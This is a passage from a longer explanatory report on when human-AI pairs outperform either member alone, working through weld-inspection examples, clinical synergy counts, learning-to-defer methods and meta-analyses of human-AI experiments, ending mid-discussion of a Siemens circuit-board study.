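Suppose the inspector rightly overrules the camera on 40 of the 50 broken-leg welds, but wrongly overrules it on 45 of the 70 where only the camera is right. The pair gets 850 + 40 + 25 = 915 welds right. This is augmentation, since the inspector alone gets 900, but the camera alone gets 920. If the inspector caught the same 40 broken legs but wrongly overruled the camera on only 30 welds, the pair would get 930 right and beat both.

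People sometimes depart from a judgement even when the machine agrees with it, for example because they take a second look. Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers this possibility. Synergy occurs exactly when

101 − 010 > 110 − 001  and  011 − 100 > 110 − 001

where each number stands for how often that pattern occurs. The right-hand side counts the cases where both members were right and the final decision was wrong, minus those where both were wrong and the final decision was right. If people spoil more agreed cases than they rescue, they have to make up for it in the disagreements.

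Both conditions follow from subtracting one count of correct decisions from another, so they hold for any data. Campagner and colleagues describe one of their clinical results as an empirical validation of the simpler theorem, but no result could have contradicted it. The theorems are more useful for finding where a pair gains and loses correct decisions. A company that knows only that its pair gets 915 welds right can't tell much about what to improve, but with the four counts it could see that it should work on the 45 needless overrides.

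### Two clinical examples

Campagner and colleagues applied the method to seven studies in medicine. In each, doctors recorded their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Two of the studies came out very differently:

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,548 | 10,580 |
| Doctor rightly overruled the AI (101) | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor wrongly overruled the AI (010) | 238 | 251 |
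| Doctor rightly gave way (011) | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor wrongly gave way (100) | 21 | 540 |
| Both right, final decision wrong (110) | 11 | 173 |
| Both wrong, final decision right (001) | 1 | 245 |
| Doctor alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Pair | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans overruled the AI in 440 of 507 disagreements, and were wrong in more than half of those 440. As a result, the pair made 36 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone, and they lost another ten in cases where the radiologists and the AI had agreed. The radiologists still improved slightly on their first judgements, so the hospital would have seen augmentation (better decisions than the radiologists alone) without synergy (better decisions than either alone).

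Both conditions hold easily in the endoscopy study. When the doctors overruled the AI, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong, and they were also right more often than wrong when they deferred to it. In cases where the doctors and the AI initially agreed, the final decisions corrected more errors than they introduced. These cases account for 72 of the 359 correct decisions that the pair gained over the doctors alone. Some of this gain may have come from looking at the video again rather than from the AI, and the two effects can't be separated using the counts.

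The radiologists had the better opportunity, because either the radiologist or the AI was right in about 95% of the knee decisions, compared with 87% in the endoscopy study. The error correlation, calculated from the same counts, was about 0.04 for the knees and 0.36 for the endoscopies. Despite these more independent errors, the combination of radiologist and AI failed because the radiologists settled the disagreements badly.

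A weld shop could collect the same counts if its inspectors recorded their judgements before seeing the camera's result. It would also have to find out which welds were really faulty, perhaps by cutting open or X-raying a sample. This costs money, but without it the shop could count how often its inspectors overrule the camera but couldn't tell whether they were right.

### The dominance trap

In all four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. In all three with synergy, the doctors were slightly more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. Their counts make it possible to test this explanation:

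| Study | AI | Doctor alone | AI alone | Pair | Doctors kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Doctors accepted right advice when they were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart ECG | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
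| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-ray | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |

In the four studies without synergy, the pairs failed because the doctors overruled the AI too often. They rejected good advice well over half the time. They also kept at least 85% of their own right answers, which suggests that working with a strong AI had not discouraged them from correcting it.

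In both the inflammatory lesion and ulcerative colitis studies, doctors accepted about a third of the right advice. Only the colitis study reached synergy, even though doctors there were slightly worse at keeping right answers. The outcomes differed because of who tended to be right when the doctors and the AI disagreed. The AI was right in 534 of 931 disagreements about lesions, but in only 519 of 1,154 about colitis. People who usually stick to their own view will do well only where they are the better judge. They lose more by this habit when the AI is more accurate, even if their behaviour doesn't change.

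The gap was also small in some cases. If the doctors in the lesion study had accepted 22 of the 350 correct suggestions they rejected, the doctors and the AI together would have beaten the AI alone.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, including all four that found no synergy. Three of those five came from the same endoscopy project. Researchers who simulate an AI choose which cases it gets wrong, and real systems may fail on different ones. Both studies with a real AI found synergy, although the spinal X-ray study used only 12 images. Seven studies can't show whether the other pairs failed to reach synergy because the AI was too accurate, because it was simulated, or for some other reason.

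These findings don't rule out a dominance trap in a factory. Doctors who must commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't simply stop looking at the case, whereas someone who watches a reliable machine for months often stops paying attention. Campagner and colleagues recommend asking for a person's judgement first, to keep people from following the machine too readily. The studies tested people under that protection, so they provide little evidence about what happens without it. But a manager who responds to the dominance trap by urging inspectors to challenge the camera more often could easily make things worse. Radiologists who behaved like those in the knee study would need advice to challenge the AI less often.

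### Fixed rules for disagreements

A company can also take the disagreements out of the inspector's hands and settle them by a rule. The simplest rules are to reject a weld only if both the inspector and the camera find a fault, or to reject it if either does. Suppose 50 of 1,000 welds are faulty, and the inspector and the camera each detect 80% of the faulty welds and pass 95% of the sound ones, with independent errors:

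| Rule | Faulty welds missed | Sound welds rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the inspector, or follow the camera | 10 | 48 | 94% |
| Reject if both find a fault | 18 | 2 | 98% |
| Reject if either finds a fault | 2 | 93 | 91% |

Measured by accuracy, the rule that requires both to find a fault achieves synergy easily, but it lets through almost twice as many faulty welds as the inspector would alone. If a missed fault costs 20 times as much as rejecting a sound weld, this rule is the most expensive of the three, and rejecting a weld when either finds a fault is the cheapest, despite being the least accurate. A company should therefore weight each type of error by its cost before deciding whether its pair has achieved synergy.

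A more sophisticated rule would follow whichever member is more confident. This sounds safe if both are calibrated, which means that of all the welds they call 90% likely to be faulty, 90% really are. It isn't safe, as these 150 invented welds show:

| Welds | Camera's probability of a fault | Inspector's probability of a fault | Actually faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
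| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The person and the machine are both perfectly calibrated, and each gets 120 welds right. But they disagree on 20 welds, and the more confident one is wrong every time. A rule that always picks the more confident answer therefore gets only 110 right, fewer than either gets alone.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that turns the members' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision does worse than the least accurate member in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same member. Averaging the probabilities and taking a majority vote both fail in this way. This happens because calibration describes each member's record over all cases, while combining their judgments well requires their records in the cases where they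 disagree.

The theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee based on calibration alone. It doesn't show that a sensible rule will usually fail, and Steyvers and colleagues found that combining confidence worked well on their photographs. Simply showing an inspector the camera's probability, which is roughly how many companies use such systems, carries no guarantee either.

Peng and colleagues identify one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated member who is completely certain, but that certainty must never be misplaced, so 95% confidence isn't enough. They suggest that one member make the decisions and the other correct only obvious errors. An inspector should overrule the camera if they can see daylight through a weld, but perhaps not if they merely have a bad feeling about it. Meehl's broken leg was a similarly obvious fact.

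A company can also solve this problem if the two members make independent errors, which it can rarely count on, or if it has records of how they perform together. In the example, the company would learn from such records that the less confident member is right in every disagreement. If it followed that member whenever the two disagreed, it would get 130 of the 150 welds right. It could not learn this from the separate track records of the inspector and the camera.

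### Passing chosen cases to a person

Deferral puts such records to use. The machine learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person, and whoever receives the case decides it alone. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the system to minimise a deferral loss. In slightly simpler notation, it is

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) · ℓ(*x*, *y*, *h*(*x*)) + *r*(*x*) · ℓₑ(*x*, *y*, *m*)]

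The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is what the machine knows about the case, and *y* is the correct answer.
- *h*(*x*) is the machine's answer, and *m* is the expert's.
- *r*(*x*) is 1 if the machine passes the case to the expert, and 0 if it decides the case itself.
- ℓ is the cost of the machine's answer, and ℓₑ is the cost of the expert's, which can include the expert's time.
- E is the average over all cases.

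If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the best policy is for the machine to hand a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about it. Suppose the camera is 85% likely to be right about a certain weld, and inspectors judge 92% of similar welds correctly. The expected loss is 0.15 if the camera decides and 0.08 if an inspector does, so the camera should hand the weld over. If each inspection also adds a loss of 0.1, the inspector's total rises to 0.18 and the camera should decide.

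Deferral would have suited the radiologists in the knee study, because it spares people from deciding when to overrule the machine, which those radiologists did badly. But it also prevents people from overruling the machine when they should. If the gas ran out last night and the camera has no data on the gas, it may confidently pass a porous weld that the inspector never sees. Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to have information that the machine lacks. The machine can learn from past cases that inspectors are better at a certain type of weld, but it can't learn from those cases that the gas ran out last night.

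Mozannar and Sontag's method also makes strong assumptions about the person. It needs a sample of the expert's past decisions on cases with known answers, and it relies on the expert performing the same way afterwards. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) explicitly defines the expert as a fixed predictor. It then adds a penalty for each of the expert's errors and a constant for each consultation.

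A real inspector's performance is less constant. The inspector sees mostly easy welds before the company installs the system and only hard ones afterwards, perhaps with a queue waiting. As in the earlier queueing example, a few more cases an hour can sharply lengthen the wait, so assuming a fixed penalty for each consultation can be badly wrong.

Researchers have begun to relax these assumptions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with limited capacity and a queue of cases, so the penalty for passing on a case depends on how busy the experts are. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system whose experts come and go, and whose accuracy may drift anywhere between perfect and random. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) use the expert's recent results to help decide whether to defer, so the system can respond to fatigue. They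 report better results than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

To track an inspector's fatigue in this way, the system needs prompt feedback on whether the inspector's recent decisions were right. Researchers with a labelled data set can look up the answer immediately. But a bad weld may take years to crack, so a factory would have to keep testing a sample of the inspector's work and get the results before the shift ended.

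### Training the machine for the pair

The machine that is most accurate alone doesn't necessarily produce the best combined decisions. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is always right on the larger group. A simple model trained alone has to fit both groups and may learn neither well. If engineers train it together with the rule for deferring to the expert, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. A camera system with limited training data could similarly specialise in the welds that inspectors find hard.

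Beating both the person and the machine is harder when the person makes the final decision. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people judge an AI largely by whether it agrees with them when they feel confident. An AI that specializes in hard cases may contradict them on easy ones, and they will then ignore it on the hard ones too. In the paper's model, people keep their own answer when they are confident. Otherwise, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of confident cases in which it agrees with them.

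Researchers tested several systems on photographs of everyday objects, which most people recognise, and dog breeds, which many people confuse. They simulated human decisions, using 4,644 real answers to estimate how accurate and confident people are. The simulated people alone got 65.1% right.

| System | AI alone | With a simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
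| Specialist in cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists, with automatic switching between them | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Training the system for the pair's accuracy produced synergy of almost six percentage points, a good result for a system no better than the people it helped. But the pair was only one percentage point more accurate than the ordinary system working alone.

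Amin and colleagues recommend the two specialists, one that imitates people's confident answers and one that handles the cases where people are unsure. This system gives the best result with a person, and a far better result without one. The researchers also stopped training their models early, at roughly human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute.

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve their accuracy simply by always following a more accurate AI. A company selling the two specialists could truthfully advertise that they raise people's accuracy by ten points, even though adding the person lowers the system's accuracy by more than seven.

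## What experiments find about people and AI working together

Amin and colleagues paired their systems with simulated people whose trust in the AI followed a formula. Real people, who are less predictable, have worked with AI systems in hundreds of experiments, on tasks from spotting fake hotel reviews to writing code, and a meta-analysis can pool the results.

### How a meta-analysis pools experiments

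One experiment may count correct answers and another minutes, so researchers first convert every result to a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

*g* = *J* × (average of the first group − average of the second) / standard deviation

The factor *J* corrects this ratio, which small samples tend to exaggerate. For *n* people in total, *J* is about 1 − 3/(4*n* − 9).

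Suppose 20 inspectors with a camera system judge 85% of welds correctly on average, 20 inspectors without one judge 80% correctly, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The difference is half a standard deviation and *J* is 0.98, so *g* is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average inspector with the camera does better than about 69% of those without it. But a manager can't work out from *g* alone how many more welds the shop will judge correctly. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 10, the same *g* would mean one more weld judged correctly in every 100, rather than five.

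The researchers then average the values of *g*, giving more weight to precise experiments. They allow the true effect to vary between experiments, so the average describes a mix of tasks and systems. An experiment that tests several AI systems yields several effect sizes, which the statistical model treats as related.

### The result from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They accepted only experiments that reported results for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. The supplement to their preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), adds two comparisons to the main ones:

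| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, AI helped people, but the better of the two working alone would have done better than the pair. To choose the better one, a company has to know which it is. If it has no idea, the pair is a reasonable hedge, since it does 0.23 worse than the better one and 1.14 better than the worse one. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro thinks many organisations overestimate the systems they have in place, and she recommends randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the combination.

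The average also hides a lot of successes. Among 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks, 140 showed synergy, or 44%.

The result depended most clearly on who was better alone. When people were better, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On bird pictures, people alone got 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%.

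Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. The published percentages allow a rough check. Assume that the two members' errors are independent and that the pair never changes an answer on which both are right, or rescues one on which both are wrong. Then 100 cases divide as follows:

| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 59 |
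| Only the AI right | 33 | 14 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 22 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 5 |
| Pair's correct answers | 69 | 90 |
| Cases with one member right that the pair settled correctly | 29 of 48 | 31 of 36 |

On these assumptions, people chose correctly in 86% of the bird cases but only 60% of the reviews, where always accepting the AI's answer would have been right 69% of the time. This fits the explanation. A habit of sticking to one's own view accounted for much of the pattern in the medical studies, but it couldn't by itself produce the 90% accuracy on birds, because someone who can't tell which of the two answers is right would score between 73% and 81%.

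### Deciding and creating

Vaccaro and colleagues also separated decision tasks, in which people choose an option or give a number, from creation tasks, in which they write or design something open-ended. Synergy was −0.27 for decision tasks and 0.19 for creation tasks. The difference is statistically significant, but only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and the confidence interval for synergy in those tasks (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero.

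They suggest that people and AI can divide creation tasks more naturally than decision tasks. A person can supply the idea for a picture or a report while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

But relative ability could explain much of this gap. On creation tasks, the pair beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52, which suggests that the AI of the time was the weaker member. On decision tasks, the pair beat the AI by 0.22 and the person by 0.65, so the AI was probably the stronger one. If relative ability does explain the gap, the benefit of pairing on creation tasks may shrink as AI gets better at creating.

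Many decisions in a plant involve numbers. Tasks with purely numerical data had the lowest synergy of any data type, at −1.08 across 24 effect sizes. MIT Sloan lists demand forecasting among the tasks on which AI alone beat both people alone and people working with AI. These results give planners reason to question their manual adjustments to software forecasts, although 24 effect sizes is a small sample.

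### The same pattern with generative AI

The effect sizes in the 2024 result may not describe work with current AI systems. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used simple classifiers from before today's leading language models. Average synergy also rose from −0.56 among papers from 2020 to 0.11 among those from 2023, which hints at progress.

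Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported in *AutoAnalysis* a new meta-analysis that is limited to generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. Language models do nearly all the work. They follow citations to find papers, screen abstracts, read the full texts, extract the numbers and update the averages on a schedule. From 15,495 records, they selected 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes.

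Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). On average, people working with generative AI therefore did better than people alone, but still worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The apparent progress up to 2023 did not carry over to these systems. Peer-reviewed experiments appear with a delay, so many participants probably used models that their makers have since replaced.

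The synergy figure is based on far less evidence than the other. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 of 451 experiments, include a measurement of the AI alone. These experiments may also differ from the rest, perhaps because their designers already suspected that the AI would do well on its own.

Several other limits affect how much weight the averages can bear:

- About 94% of the variation between synergy results reflects something other than sampling error. One company's pair could easily do much better or worse than −0.35. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the average moved to −0.20, which is still a significant loss.
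- Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, a common sign that disappointing small studies go unpublished. The 0.53 may therefore be too high. The test for synergy found no significant asymmetry of this kind.
- Chance helps to decide which member looks better in an experiment, so the better of two measured averages tends to be slightly too high. This makes synergy look a little worse than it is, mostly in small experiments.
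- The comparisons between types of study are exploratory. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and the characteristics overlap.

The automated pipeline could add errors. The three researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and they call this a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. A second AI agent, from a different developer's model family, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, but even if it missed nothing, nearly one in ten papers overall could still contain such errors. Agreement between two language models is also weak evidence against mistakes that both tend to make. Still, random extraction errors would be unlikely to reproduce so closely the pattern found in 2024, when people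 extracted the data by hand.

### Separate subtasks

In the update, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the work had higher augmentation and synergy than those that did not. The *p*-value for synergy is 0.031, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in 100. Testing 20 characteristics should produce about one result below 0.05 by chance, so this finding is encouraging but not conclusive.

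The 2024 collection contained only three experiments of this kind. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87 that rules out very little, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe the designs in enough detail to show what a division of labour can mean:

| Experiment | Division of work | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, assessing patients | Physical therapists correct which features matter, and the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
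| Hemmer and colleagues, classifying images | The AI keeps images on which it expects to do better and passes on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lai and colleagues, summarising posts | The AI writes a draft, and a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

Hemmer's system is a form of deferral, while in Lee's experiment the therapists supplied something the AI lacked and the AI combined it with its own work. In both experiments the AI did better than the person and the pair did better than the AI, so synergy is possible even when the machine is stronger. In the summarising experiment the AI was the weaker member and wrote the first draft, and the edited drafts were not as good as the summaries people wrote from scratch.

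A furnace operator could do what the therapists did by telling the optimising system that a sensor reads low and letting it recalculate every setpoint. That would use the operator's knowledge without asking them to guess 20 new temperatures. Malone would go further. He told MIT Sloan that companies need to redesign the whole process of working together, and that this matters more than dividing up the existing subtasks.

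### Explanations and feedback

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made a negligible difference to synergy, although designers often hope they will help people decide when to trust an AI. Synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference either, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give both topics less attention.

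In May 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues replied in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most participants had no chance to learn. They reexamined the same 74 studies and found that only 10 told participants the correct answer afterwards, which is called outcome feedback. Without it, a participant can read 30 persuasive explanations and never find out that ten of them supported wrong answers.

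They then estimated synergy separately for each combination:

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Only the loss from explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero. The gain from explanations with feedback is uncertain and rests on 24 effect sizes. The evidence for a difference between the two is stronger. Among studies with explanations, the data are about 21 times more likely if feedback matters than if it doesn't, compared with only 2.4 times across all studies.

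None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something other than feedback may explain the better results in the studies that gave it. Berger and colleagues added each of the characteristics from the original meta-analysis to their model, and the direction of the result stayed the same every time. In three studies with data on individual cases, they also found that participants learned to follow a better AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from.

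*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), published in September, has a more cautious title than the May version of the work. The May version stated that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can learn to check the AI. The September version changes "only" to "mainly", which suits the evidence better, and calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

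The October update links explanations to greater augmentation, the pair's improvement over the person alone, without mentioning feedback. This only seems to point the other way, because a pair can improve on the person and still do worse than the AI. Suppose a person alone gets 70% right, an AI gets 85%, and the two together get 78% without explanations and 82% with them. Explanations have raised augmentation from 8 points to 12, perhaps because people accept more of the AI's answers, but the pair is still 3 points worse than the AI. To beat it, people would have to reject its wrong answers, and an explanation that makes every answer more convincing won't help them do that. Feedback might, because it shows them which explanations accompany mistakes.

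This reconciles the two results but does not prove that either is causal. In the older collection, explanations made no difference even to augmentation. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than a classifier that highlights a few words, or the newer experiments with explanations may have used stronger AI.

### When the AI is the better member

AI systems have overtaken people on a growing list of tasks, which Margondai and colleagues say includes graduate science questions, competition mathematics and structured medical diagnosis. They describe a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 hardly helped doctors with diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access got a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone got 92%.

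Even a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and wrongly overrules 3% of its right answers. If the AI gets 73 cases in 100 right, the reviewer raises the total to about 84. If it gets 98 right, the reviewer corrects one error but spoils about three right answers, which lowers the total to 96. The reviewer stops being useful once the AI is right about 94% of the time.

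Before-and-after comparisons would not reveal this change. In the October update, augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger member. A company that measures only how much the system helps its staff may therefore record its largest gains when the staff have started to make the system perform worse.

Margondai and colleagues conclude that people should move towards specifying the work, handling exceptions, checking results and taking responsibility for them, while companies openly automate the rest. They say the remaining human advantages include long tasks that need high reliability, truly new problems and knowing when one is wrong, but concede that several of these gaps narrowed while they were writing. Their proposal is sensible, but most of the experiments pooled here tested only checking, and people have done worst when checking a stronger system.

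### From the laboratory to the plant

The industrial claim usually concerns people who supervise a machine that acts by itself, and these experiments provide almost no evidence about that. When Berger and colleagues classified the 370 effect sizes by how much the AI did, they found only two from systems that carried out a decision unless a person vetoed it. In the rest, the AI offered one or more solutions and the person chose. The results therefore apply much better to an operator who approves setpoints than to one who watches the system change them.

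The typical experiment was also short and simple. Participants judged a median of 30 cases, usually in one session, and never had to manage a second task, let alone an alarm flood like the one at Toledo.

Operators could become better partners than the participants in these experiments because they have years to learn, but they learn from the machine's mistakes, and a good industrial system makes few. Someone who judges 30 cases with an AI that is right 73% of the time sees about eight errors in one sitting. An operator who reviews 30 recommendations per shift from a system that errs once in 1,000 would wait about 33 shifts for the first error and more than a year for the eighth. Berger and colleagues also write that useful feedback must be accurate and timely, and operators may not discover a bad decision for months. Professional expertise doesn't obviously make up for this, since the 2024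 meta-analysis estimated the same synergy, −0.23, for experts and for other participants.

Experimenters also decide in advance which answers are correct. Nobody in these studies had to notice that a customer now needed the steel by tonight, or that the formula ignored wear on the brick lining. "AI alone" in an experiment means an AI whose goal a person has already set correctly, and a plant that removed its operators would still need people to set that goal. The 2024 meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI can do alone, because its method required a score for each working alone.

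Most of the experiments also count every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including alongside a more accurate AI if they prevent rare and very expensive mistakes. Suppose a furnace operator spoils three good setpoints a day at €100 each, or about €110,000 a year, but prevents a €500,000 accident every four years. The operator makes the system less accurate but saves the steelworks about €15,000 a year overall. An experiment with 30 cases would record the spoiled setpoints and almost certainly miss the accident.

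## What studies inside companies and on industrial tasks find

Experiments on industrial tasks are much scarcer than those on hotel reviews and photographs, and hardly any measure how the person and the machine perform alone and together. But several record what people changed in the machine's output, and this gives some idea of which overrides help.

### A game about ordering stock

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, studied how much of a product to order, a decision that supply-chain planners make all the time. In their game, the player sees the current stock, past demand and a short product description, then places an order that may take several periods to arrive. Each unit sold earns a margin *p*, and each unit left over at the end of a period costs *h*. The score is

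max(total profit / (*p* × total demand), 0)

A score of 1 would mean the player met all demand and never had anything left over. A player who loses money gets 0.

Two machines can play the game. One is a formula from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how much stock to order. It calculates a target stock from past demand, the promised delivery time, the margin and the holding cost, then orders enough to reach that target, up to a cap. The other is a language model that receives the formula's proposed order and can change it.

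In a classroom experiment, 69 people played up to three games each, based on real sales data. They worked under a different arrangement each time, in random order. Baek and colleagues also ran the machines on the same games without people:

| Who places the order | Who advises | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Nobody | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula | 0.482 |
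| Language model | Formula, plus a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person | Formula and language model | 0.534 |

People did best when they had advice from both the formula and the language model and placed the orders themselves. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the person without the language model and the language model without the person. Chance is a very unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.0001). This looks like synergy, but nobody played without any advice, so we don't know how people would have scored on their own. The formula did badly in these three games, so its advice may even have lowered their scores.

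In the arrangement closest to the industrial claim, the language model placed the orders and a person could only give it written guidance. This arrangement scored slightly lower than the model alone. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the guidance helped. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models, or better ways of turning guidance into orders, could change this result.

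People using a model can also score higher on average than either people alone or the model alone, even when no individual beats both their own solo score and the model's. Suppose half the players score 0.4 without the model, the other half score 0.6, and the model alone scores 0.5. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but each player only matches the better of their own score and the model's.

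Baek and colleagues therefore also compared people's scores with the better of what they and the model would each have scored separately. By this stricter measure, the average gain was 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 in the three games, and only the first differs clearly from zero. Nobody played the same game twice, so these figures compare different groups of people.

They also prove a lower limit on the share of people who gained. Let *a* be the better of a person's own score and the model's, and let *b* be the person's score with the model's help. For any score *t*,

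share who gained ≥ (share with *a* ≤ *t*) − (share with *b* ≤ *t*)

For example, if *a* is at most 0.5 for 70% of people but *b* is at most 0.5 for only 10%, at least 60% must have gained. Baek and colleagues use the value of *t* that gives the highest lower limit, and estimate that at least 61%, 30% and 36% of people gained in the three games. Some of these gains may be luck, because the language model's results vary between runs and *a* uses its average. A person who accepted every recommendation could still score above that average and count as having gained.

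The machines also played 1,320 games without people. The formula alone scored 0.445, the language model Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494, and the model scored 0.538 when it could revise the formula's orders. The combination did better because the two fail in different situations. The formula was better when demand was steady (0.802 against 0.653), partly because the model sometimes treated random variation as a trend. When about a quarter of orders never arrived, the formula kept counting the lost orders as on their way and scored 0.154, compared with the model's 0.353. A company may therefore get some of the benefit it expects from a person by adding a second, different machine.

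The language model responded too little to changes in margin and holding cost. A good player keeps more stock when the margin is high relative to the holding cost. As *p*/(*p* + *h*) rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the formula, but only from 74% to 76% under the model. A manager who tells the model about a new holding cost may therefore find that its orders hardly change.

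### Experiments that leave out one member

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in Organization Science in 2026, describes a 2024 experiment with more realistic work. In it, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams of two, and with or without an assistant that used the language model GPT-4. Each team had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

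Compared with people who worked alone without AI, quality was higher by:

- 0.24 standard deviations for teams without AI
- 0.37 for individuals with AI
- 0.39 for teams with AI

One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. The difference between teams with and without AI could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24), and teams with AI averaged barely higher than individuals with AI.

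This is good evidence of augmentation for individuals, but it can't show synergy because none of the four groups used AI alone. If GPT-4 could have written equally good proposals from the same briefs, the company would have needed the professionals only to choose among them. The researchers find that AI mainly improved the ideas, while human judgement remained useful for selecting them. The AI groups also had an extra hour of training with recommended prompts and wrote considerably longer proposals, which the experts may have favoured for their length.

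Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed faulty boards. An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Some of the 48 workers in the final sample saw only the score, while others also saw a heatmap that marked suspicious areas of the picture. The experiment tested the AI alone but did not test workers without it.

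The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty boards that workers rejected and the share of sound boards that they approved. It was 88.6% for workers with only the score, 95.6% for the AI alone and 96.3% for workers with the heatmap. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong about just five boards. It missed two faulty ones and rejected three sound ones. From these rates, it is possible to estimate what the average worker's overrides did:

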